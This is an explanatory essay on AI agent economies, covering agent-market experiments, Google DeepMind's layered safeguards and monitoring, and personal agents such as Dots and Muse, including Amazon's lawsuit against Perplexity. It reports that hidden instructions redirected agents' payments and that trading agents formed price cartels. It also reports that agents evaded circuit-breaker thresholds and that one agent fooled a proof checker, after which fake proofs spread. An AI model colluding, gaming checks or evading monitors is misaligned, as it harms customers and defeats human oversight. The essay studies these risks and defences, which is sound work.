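The volunteers were all Anthropic staff trading cheap goods with colleagues, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other markets. But the experiment raises a problem for the auction proposal, because people with weaker agents did worse even though everybody started with an equal budget ($100), as Dworkin's scheme requires.

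Auctions also depend on agents having accurate information about what their users want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices traded books through agents, each of which had a five-minute chat to learn its user's taste. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agents put 61% of the possible pairs in the same order as their users, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. Bids based on so little information would not reliably send scarce resources to the people who valued them most.

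### Experiments in sealed markets

Microsoft built a market of the deliberate, sealed kind for research. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had agents for invented customers search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's benefit from a deal was

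benefit = value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the deal included everything the customer had asked for and 0 if anything was missing. The value was twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $15 on average, its value is therefore $30, and a customer who gets it for $12 gains $18. If the restaurant lacks the parking that the customer asked for, the same purchase is a loss of $12.

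When the search function returned the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest total benefit possible. They did worse with a more realistic search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the list from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. This typically gave the first offer an advantage of 10 to 30 times over later ones. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their products. This would encourage the kind of speed race that Tomašev and colleagues compare to high-frequency trading.

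Some businesses in the experiment used fake awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions to attract customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to the dishonest business. Newer models are now in use. The experiment also left out learning, so a customer's agent could not avoid a business that had cheated it before.

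A sandbox economy steers agents through prices and rewards, so it works only if the agents respond to them. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town of 100 agents, with a ledger that keeps the amount of money constant in every transaction. When the researchers sharply increased demand from tourists, businesses took in more money, but wages barely moved and very few menu prices changed, according to Neely's summary in *When a town of AI agents cannot coordinate* (2026). The agents could buy, sell and pay competently, yet the economy adjusted poorly. If agents in a mission economy responded as weakly, a higher reward for saving water might barely change how much they saved.

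Agents respond to one another when they set prices, though not always to their customers' benefit. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product at the same cost, each told to maximise its own profit. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, agents with a private chat channel agreed on a minimum price by the third round. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and every model tested used the message channel to form a cartel.

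Blocking private chats between agents may not be enough to stop them from coordinating prices. Without private chats, Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public list of offers. This alone doesn't prove collusion, because competition can also bring sellers with equal costs to the same price. But Baronchelli cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms consistently charged more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents based on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. A firm could therefore benefit from something like a price agreement even if none of its staff made one.

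### Who answers for the result

Baronchelli finds the DeepMind warning about an accidental economy persuasive, but thinks the main question is the political one of who decides the terms on which agents deal with one another. A person who authorises an agent to bargain is bound by what it agrees to, but thousands of such bargains also produce going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised and everyone's agent has to work within. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms, but would prefer to divide power among different institutions, as existing markets do. The test is whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

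Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. That could work for a team of agents that one company runs, because the company has assets and an address. It is harder to apply to unconnected sellers whose agents drift towards the same high price, since the agents have no common owner and may never have exchanged a message.

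## Google DeepMind's safeguards for networks of agents

In December 2025, three months after proposing the sandbox economy, Tomašev and other Google DeepMind researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety*. The paper considers the possibility that agents in such a market could have limited abilities individually but general intelligence as a group. It proposes letting that collective intelligence develop only inside infrastructure that people monitor and can slow down or stop.

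### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Most safety research assumes that AGI will be a single system, which its developer can test before release. According to the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability may instead appear first in groups of more limited agents with complementary skills and tools. Suppose a company wants to open a shop abroad. One agent translates the lease, a second checks it against local law, a third works out the taxes, and a fourth hires the other three and combines their results. None of them could do the whole job alone. If agents could form groups like this for nearly every kind of work, the network would have general intelligence even though nobody had built or released an AGI.

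Testing the translation agent would reveal little about what the group can do. The group might exist for only an hour, and its members might belong to four companies. The DeepMind researchers therefore want to regulate the dealings between agents. They think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can record messages and payments more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning.

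The hypothesis draws heavily on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model of advanced AI that Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler described AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, such as translation or the development of new AI services. Since AI research also consists of tasks, services could speed it up without any single system rewriting itself. Eventually the services would cover almost everything people want done. In a talk the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler said this comprehensiveness fills the role that generality plays in AGI.

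Drexler was fairly optimistic about control. He thought people could limit each service to a bounded task, and could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop without slowing it down. He also argued that collusion among highly capable question-answering systems is easy to disrupt. The price-fixing experiments with trading agents suggest that collusion is harder to prevent when the participants profit from it. *Reframing Superintelligence* left open how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent, and the DeepMind proposal is largely about that problem.

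A large number of agents doesn't seem to be enough for collective intelligence. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, through agents that looked like ordinary members. On hard reasoning problems, the community did far worse than a leading model working alone. Most posts got no reply, even when the task was as simple as counting in sequence. The agents that did reply often combined scattered information correctly, so the group failed mainly because its members rarely replied to one another.

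MoltBook doesn't require agents to cooperate, whereas a market would pay them to. A well-designed agent market could therefore supply the coordination that MoltBook lacks and bring patchwork AGI closer, which is awkward for the DeepMind proposal. Others at Google still take the patchwork AGI hypothesis seriously, and *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) restated it in September. The DeepMind researchers argue that the safeguards would be useful even if a single AGI came first, since several AGIs would also have to deal with one another.

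### Four layers of safeguards

The proposal follows defence in depth, which means using several safeguards, here arranged in four layers, so that one failure does not cause a disaster.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit what agents can do to one another and to the outside world | Gateways, verified owners, roles, logs, reputation, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for every agent in the market | Resistance to attacks, a reliable way to stop the agent, a sandbox of its own |
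| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that the rules did not anticipate | Risk indicators, trained human overseers, test attacks, investigation tools |
| Regulation | Give outside institutions authority over the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on monopolies, international standards |

The researchers concede that it may not be possible to fully contain an individual agent, so the other layers have to limit the damage if one escapes its sandbox. Private companies would do part of the regulators' work. An insurer could charge more for a risky agent or refuse to cover it, and the market could exclude uninsured agents. Governments could also license auditors and insurers to compete in checking that agents meet public safety standards.

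### One agent's path to a blocked payment

Suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to compare timber suppliers. The agent first has to meet the market's safety standards. It must resist common attacks, stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, and run in a local sandbox. The market's certifiers repeat their tests periodically because the tests improve and new attacks appear.

The furniture maker then registers the agent in a central directory. The directory gives the agent a cryptographic identifier that others can't forge and links it to the company's verified legal identity. If the agent creates a helper, the link to the company extends to the helper.

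The company registers the agent as a "data analyst". This role determines which APIs the agent may call and which parts of a database it may search. The agent can look up timber prices but can't make payments. For a task with serious consequences, the company would also have to deposit a bond.

A smart contract, a program that pays out when certain conditions are met, could limit the agent's computing power and list the data it must not use. The program can check those conditions, but it can't assess the quality of a comparison of suppliers. The proposal would leave that to an AI judge from an independent body, and the judge would itself need protection against manipulation.

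The agent collects prices through a vetted API gateway instead of browsing the web freely. If one supplier's catalogue contains a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to a stranger's account, filters in the market should remove the instruction before the agent reads it. If they miss it and the agent obeys, the gateway will reject the payment request because the agent's data analyst role doesn't permit payments. If the role did permit them, a person would have to approve this one first.

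The market records the request in an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the codes that follow. Investigators can trace the payment request back to the catalogue.

The agent's reputation also suffers, and other participants may refuse to deal with it. The market can freeze its bond and revoke its credentials within seconds. In this example, however, the furniture maker is the victim. The proposal allows the market to take the bond only after an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, but it also calls for blocking suspicious agents quickly. A dishonest company could therefore get a rival's agent suspended by tricking it into making a forbidden request.

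Circuit breakers respond to problems that involve many agents. If 500 agents act on the same misleading catalogue and their requests suddenly multiply, the market can raise the price of each transaction or limit how many requests those agents may make. In the worst case, it can pause all non-essential activity until overseers establish what happened.

The safeguards work well here because the payment is clearly outside the agent's role. If the hidden instruction had been to rank that supplier first, every request would have been within the agent's permissions, so the gateway would have had nothing to block, and the AI judge might have accepted the report.

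### Controls on growing capability

The proposal also covers the possibility that a group of agents improves itself faster than people can respond. Its permanent safeguard is to divide the market into sub-markets. An agent in the sub-market for running code can call one in the sub-market for data only through a monitored gateway that deliberately slows the request.

Other controls take effect only when monitoring detects a sudden change. Triggers could include an agent that creates many new agents, a group that takes over much of the available computing power, or a jump in success rates on test problems. The market would then quarantine the agents and impose strict quotas on their resources. In an emergency, operators could slow down all dealings between agents or switch off high-risk APIs, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

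Overseers would try to find such groups early by searching records of which agents deal with each other. They can draw these records as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each exchange. A cluster deserves attention if its members increasingly work with one another, acquire more resources and begin to solve harder problems. The researchers call this a possible "intelligence core". But a successful company's agents would probably produce a similar pattern. The search is also difficult because owners can delete and restart agents, and agents can copy themselves or act through others.

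The researchers expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want overseers to change the trigger conditions and keep them secret from participants. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated such agents in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* and measured "toxicity", the average estimated probability that an accepted deal is harmful. When three of eight agents stayed just below the level at which the market would freeze them, toxicity reached 0.353, compared with 0.300 in a baseline market with different agents and no controls. The market with the evasive agents also had the highest total welfare of the seven scenarios, so an operator who looked only at economic results would have thought it was doing very well.

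In these simulations, a stricter circuit breaker sometimes made the market more toxic. Freezing agents at a toxicity of 0.35 kept the market's overall toxicity at 0.300, with total welfare of 109. Lowering the limit to 0.20 cut welfare to 38 and raised toxicity to 0.335. Loosening it to 0.50 raised welfare to 144, but toxicity was 0.333. In another scenario, with hostile agents, the safeguards eventually shut down all trade. Most of the agents in the main simulations followed fixed scripts, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to real markets, but the results suggest that operators will have to tune a circuit breaker on the market where they plan to use it.

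### The leakage problem

The DeepMind researchers acknowledge a "leakage problem". An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets its work out can also let out a dangerous capability or spread a failure. A sealed market would be of little use, so they prefer a permeable sandbox in which people define, monitor and restrict every input and output.

Anthropic's trouble with Cowork's approved domain shows that designers can misjudge even a channel they know about. Agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident also coordinated in ways their developer had not intended, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

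The researchers would start with narrow, controllable uses and compare several market designs before opening more channels. In their earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggested that high-risk sectors might have to test agents in a sealed sandbox first, while low-risk sectors might not.

Human approval is the most obvious way to control the remaining channels. The proposal wants people to check agents' outputs, such as code they run, payments and messages to outsiders, before these affect the real world. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 200 outside requests an hour, and one review takes 30 seconds:

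1,000 × 200 × 30 seconds = 6,000,000 seconds, or about 1,667 hours

About 1,667 people would have to review requests at the same time, which is more than one reviewer per agent. If the market ran day and night and reviewers worked eight-hour shifts, it would need about 5,000 of them, before allowing for breaks and holidays, and few businesses would use agents if they had to pay for that many reviewers.

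Reviewing only 1% of requests takes about 17 people at a time, but safety then depends on the filter that chooses which requests they see. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 requests in an hour are harmful and the filter finds 90% of them. The reviewers see 18 harmful requests among 2,000, and the other two go through with no human check, which adds up to 48 a day. The reviewers also see about 110 harmless requests for every harmful one, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that their attention will fade.

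The researchers themselves warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers. They suggest that weaker AI systems could help supervise stronger ones, but say the safety of this approach needs more study. Reviewing a small share of requests can still make sense for rare actions that are easy to recognise as serious, such as large payments, but it is much less reliable against a leak that an agent spreads over many ordinary requests.

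### Whether the layers fail independently

The DeepMind researchers present many of their measures as open research problems. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from the company and several partners for research on the safety of groups of agents. The Context's *DeepMind Bets on Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) lists realistic test environments, including virtual marketplaces, as one of the program's four priorities. The funders expected to choose recipients in autumn 2026, so these projects will not produce results soon.

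The case for several layers of safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if they always fail in the same situations, the risk is 10%, ten times the risk with the single safeguard.

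*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how close real safeguards come to being independent of one another. The test used 1,119 sample agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 written rules for matching patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.4% of these actions, close to the actual 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would have left 1.1% missed by both, but the actual figure was 5.2%. On a stricter count, Yang estimates that any two judges, even two from different companies, are worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and one judge are worth about two.

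More capable judges may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. An AI judge, an AI overseer and an AI filter may therefore provide much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Yang's results suggest that an operator who already has one AI judge would benefit more from adding written rules than from adding a second judge.

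Yang also found that five conclusions depended on how the study counted actions that a safeguard referred to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. These count as catches only if somebody reviews them properly, so the staffing problem remains. The samples also included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knows the written rules can phrase an action so that none of them applies. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% on an unfamiliar set of actions.

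The DeepMind layers also share some parts. Roles, reputation and legal liability all rely on the central directory. If somebody steals a company's cryptographic key, the gateway may approve the thief's requests, the log will record the wrong owner and the company's reputation will suffer.

### Whether safer agents can compete

Safety checks take computing power and time. A customer who can't tell a careful agent from a careless one may choose whichever is cheaper, which could drive careful agents out of the market. The DeepMind researchers propose certificates that let safer agents charge more, but they admit that the costs and risks of a complex task are sometimes impossible to estimate in advance.

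The safeguards would also include taxes on the harm agents do to others. For example, agents that add useless text to a shared database make it slower and less accurate for everyone. The market could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% the same as existing ones, and a low fee for new, verified information. Small taxes on each interaction could discourage agents from flooding others with offers.

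In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulations, raising the tax on transactions from zero to 30% cut total welfare from 136 to 72 and slightly increased toxicity. Making agents pay the full cost of their expected harm reduced welfare from 262 to −68 and left toxicity unchanged. But the scripted agents could not respond to a tax by behaving better, so the simulations could hardly have shown the benefit that the DeepMind researchers expect. In a further experiment, the market charged for harm and also adapted its standard for accepting deals, and toxicity fell by 34%.

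Developers can also train agents to behave better in markets. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports that ordinary agents produced volatility and fraud in simulated markets, and that additional training helped them regulate themselves. Owners would still need a reason to choose the trained agents over others that earned more.

According to the news site tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026. The agents shared a library of what they had learned. One of them discovered how to fool the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems.

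Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and that about a quarter objected. Without prompting from people, the objectors examined the fake proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints. But skybrian points out in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, on the forum Tildes, that nobody was monitoring the complaint box. Agents may be useful monitors, but in this case their reports had no effect on the cheating.

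Sanctions may work better than instructions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) responds to the DeepMind paper with a system of written rules, evidence and penalties that operates outside the agents. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on pairs of AI agents acting as firms, which chose how much of several products to sell. Firms in such markets often collude by each specialising in a different product.

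Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules. Telling the firms not to collude did not reliably reduce it. When software detected signs of collusion in the market's public results and applied penalties from a published list, the rate fell to 5.6%. The firms were still free to choose their quantities, so the penalties appear to have changed their choices. This is the best evidence so far for the DeepMind approach, though two firms with public sales figures are much easier to police than thousands of agents with private contracts.

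Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also published their experiment's rules and penalties in advance, whereas the DeepMind researchers want to hide some trigger conditions so that agents can't evade them. Published rules let an owner see why the market imposed a penalty and challenge it. A market could publish what it forbids and keep only the details of detection secret, as tax authorities do with audits.

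### Who controls the market, and why agents would stay

Somebody has to run the directory, the gateways and the circuit breakers. The DeepMind researchers warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take control of this infrastructure and then disable the safeguards or use them against others. Whoever controlled the directory could exclude a competitor from the whole market by revoking its agents' credentials.

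The Google DeepMind researchers propose having several independent oversight bodies and preventing any person, company or group of agents from gaining too much computing power. They also call for ways to keep the overseers accountable, but don't say who would appoint or dismiss them. This gap is serious because the operator of a market with a single directory has more power than most existing online platforms do.

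Other ways of setting the rules have their own weaknesses. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a separate design for agent markets, compares a central authority with voting and automatic rules. Agents that can vote may coordinate to lower the safety standards. An automatic rule might set the standard at a certain rank in the population, such as the score that 80% of agents exceed, but that standard would fall whenever agents in general became less safe.

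Owners also need a reason to keep their agents in the market. A trustworthy market offers reliable partners and a way to recover losses. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's experiments, agents based on GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, rejected about 73 of 80 possible deals in a market with deceptive participants. Agents like these might prefer a market that verifies identities and punishes fraud.

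But an owner who already has trusted partners gains less from verification and still has to pay taxes, post bonds and accept delays. Owners with something to hide have the strongest reason to leave. The DeepMind researchers want harmonised international standards so that unsafe agents have nowhere to go. Until such standards exist, the market can exert pressure mainly by refusing to do business with outsiders, which works only if it contains enough customers and services that agents can't find elsewhere.

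## Personal agents and the websites that admit or refuse them

The personal agents that companies sell in 2026 work on the ordinary web, so they don't need a designed market. A personal agent acts for one person across that person's accounts, for example by reading email, comparing prices and filling in order forms. Its maker can confine it on the maker's own computers, much as Anthropic confines its coding agent, but the shops, banks and airlines whose websites it visits decide whether to let it in.

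### What Dots and Muse may do

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. A Dot can keep working on a standing assignment after the user closes ChatGPT. At first, using one on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that Dots use a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

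OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier. The Dot looks up the shop's price-match policy without asking, but starts a refund request only after the user approves. Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password. In the US, users approve purchases through Wallet. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so users will be able to copy a Dot into an email conversation.

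ChatGPT also has general settings for connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users can decide when ChatGPT may read from an account and when it may act there, and they can disconnect the account later. But OpenAI warns business customers that restricting an app's actions does not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data.

Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. People talk to it in the Muse app or in WhatsApp, and it works on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that has its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The technology news site SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps among the accounts that Muse needs. A program called Sentinel checks everything that leaves the virtual machine against authorisation policies. Sentinel is therefore a gateway, though Meta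 both runs it and makes the agent.

Muse can compare products after the user has closed the app, but it needs the user's approval at the checkout. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), the user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method.

Both products let the agent gather information freely and require approval before it spends money. People probably read these approval requests more carefully than programmers read Claude Code's prompts, because most households make only a few purchases a week. But if a malicious email tricks an agent into sending the user's private messages to a stranger, there is no purchase to approve, so the user has to rely on other checks.

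Records of what an agent did are easier to obtain in some settings than in others. In some large workspaces, authorised administrators can obtain logs of conversations and app activity. In a dispute over an ordinary person's agent, the evidence may be split among the user's device, their account and the AI company's systems, as ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* points out.

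Meta says it built Muse to work for billions of people worldwide, but that doesn't show how many people use it. The price of ChatGPT Pro probably kept the number of people with Dots fairly small until December.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Both companies could have sold an assistant that only gives advice. The writer Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives a general explanation of why developers go further. Some people interested in AI safety had hoped for "tool" AIs, which provide information and leave the action to humans, as a map program suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete such tools because agents are more useful and learn more.

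The television refund shows why agents are more useful than tools. A tool would report the lower price, but the user would still have to find the shop's policy, check whether the purchase qualified and write the request. Many people would never get round to it and would lose the $300. Waiting for a human is a bigger disadvantage when tasks are more frequent or more urgent. A company that requires human action at every step will tend to lose customers to one that doesn't.

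An agent can also choose what to look at next. If the policy page is unclear, it can open another page or ask the shop, and it later finds out whether the request succeeded. Branwen expected systems that choose their own data, calculations and experiments to become better than tools even at answering questions. If he was right, wider access would make an AI more capable as well as more convenient.

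So far, Dots and Muse support the first half of this argument better than the second. Meta advertises that Muse learns from conversations and improves over time, but an agent that remembers that its user dislikes early flights is learning much less than Branwen had in mind.

Many jobs don't need an agent. If a narrow tool can do the job, permission to act adds risk and little value. A program that watches an internet bill for increases only needs to read one bill a month and send an alert. Someone looking for a flat will want to see the place before signing, so an AI that only lists suitable flats has done most of what it can. Drexler proposes extending this idea to nearly all work, with a collection of bounded AI services.

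This is a good argument for limiting an AI's access during a particular task, but it doesn't show that people will choose narrow tools. Most people would rather have one assistant than thirty, and that assistant needs enough access for its most demanding job. It may then keep that access during easier jobs, even though a Dot that can sign in to a shop to request a refund doesn't need that ability while it looks for flats. A company could offer a general agent and still grant permissions task by task, which would preserve much of the safety of narrow tools.

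### How a website admits an agent

A website that wants to serve agents can offer an official API. An airline's API might let agents search flights and check bookings, but not change a passenger's name. The airline can remove any operation that causes trouble.

The airline also needs to know which customer an agent represents. If the customer gives the agent a password, the agent can do whatever the customer can do. A standard called OAuth avoids this. The customer signs in on the airline's own page, which lists the permissions the agent requests, such as reading bookings. If the customer agrees, the airline gives the agent's software a token, a long code that works only for those operations. The agent never sees the password, and the customer or the airline can cancel the token without affecting anything else. OpenAI uses OAuth for ChatGPT's connected apps, according to its *App Security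 Whitepaper*.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting AI models to tools and data. Connecting ten AI products to twenty services could take 200 separate pieces of software without a shared format, but MCP reduces this to 30, one for each product and each service.

A service that uses MCP runs a server, a program that gives the AI product a list of the service's tools and carries out the model's requests to use them. The service can combine MCP with OAuth, so that a token determines which tools an agent may use. *Connected apps*, a guide to DataHub's data service, describes this arrangement and says users can revoke a connected app's tokens with immediate effect.

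MCP standardises the connection but doesn't make it safe. A tool's result can contain hidden instructions, just as a web page can, and a badly designed server can give an agent far too much power. MCP also doesn't help an agent enter a site that offers no server. An agent with a browser can still use such a site by reading the screen and clicking as a person would.

### How an agent can identify itself

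Since the 1990s, websites have used a public file called robots.txt to state which programs may fetch which pages, though programs can ignore it. In 2025, Amazon used the file to ask six more AI-related crawlers to stay away, including programs from Meta, Google and Huawei, according to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*.

A browser also sends a user-agent string with each request, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version. An agent can identify itself there, but its maker can just as easily copy the string of an ordinary browser. A newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, makes an agent's identity harder to fake. The agent's maker adds a digital signature to each request, and the website checks it against the maker's published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, signed its requests this way.

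The table compares three ways for an agent to reach a customer's account.

| Route | What the website knows | How the website can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Official API or MCP server, with a token | Which product is connecting, for which customer, with which permissions | Cancel the token or remove a tool |
| Browser with a signature | Which company makes the agent | Refuse requests with that signature |
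| Browser that looks like a customer's | Only that somebody has signed in | Guess from behaviour, with the risk of blocking real customers |

Agents that identify themselves are at a disadvantage because they are the easiest to block. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and then confine them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that complies can't enter a customer's account. A website that wants agents to identify themselves has to offer them something in return.

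When a Dot asks a shop for a refund, a valid signature could prove that the request comes from OpenAI's system. The shop still wouldn't know who is responsible for the agent or whether that person approved the request. DeepMind's proposed agent market would solve part of this problem with registered identities, but the open web has no such register.

Chan and colleagues describe several of the missing pieces in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Identity binding would link an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them. Certification would let others check claims about the agent, for example that it asks for approval before it spends money. An agent ID would distinguish one agent from thousands of others by the same maker, so a shop could block the one that misbehaves and keep serving the rest. Separate channels would keep agents' traffic apart from people's,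 so a site could shut out agents in an emergency and stay open to people. The shop would also need somewhere to report an incident and a way to reverse mistaken actions.

Identity binding could also let every website track every user's errands. But a shop rarely needs a customer's name in advance, so it could accept a code that a trusted third party links to a person only if there is a dispute.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

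The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon's attempt to keep the Assistant out of its store led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how US hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Much of the case depends on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

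1. A customer asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The browser follows the instructions and requests the next page from Amazon, using the customer's own computer and account.

Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before suing the company. Perplexity agreed but later resumed, and Amazon sent a formal demand in the autumn of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Perplexity called the demand "bullying". Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

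Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. It complained that Comet did not identify its agent, so Amazon couldn't tell the agent's activity from a person's. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also said that agents created privacy risks, made shopping worse, and forced it to filter out their page views before charging advertisers.

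Perplexity replied that it is the customer who visits the site, using a tool the customer has chosen. It compared the Assistant to the Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. Perplexity said Amazon's real motive was to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were among those who supported Perplexity in a joint brief to the appeals court.

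In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained. Chesney reasoned that the customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's, relying on an earlier case in which the company Power Ventures kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, suspended the order during the appeal (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

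On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA applies to a person or company that intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges decided that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with its help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

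The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" under hacking law and to the facts before them, as McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, so it does not establish a general right to send agents anywhere. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind customers, so a customer who uses a forbidden agent might lose an account or even face a legal claim.

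On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The August ruling depended heavily on what those servers do, so new evidence about them could matter a great deal.

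### The block on Muse

Amazon can block an agent it recognises without winning in court. On 20 September, it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

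Amazon objects that Meta never announced that Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage that the agent can use without reading its contents. Both statements can be true, because Meta's system could store a password that the model never sees, and Amazon might reasonably object to that.

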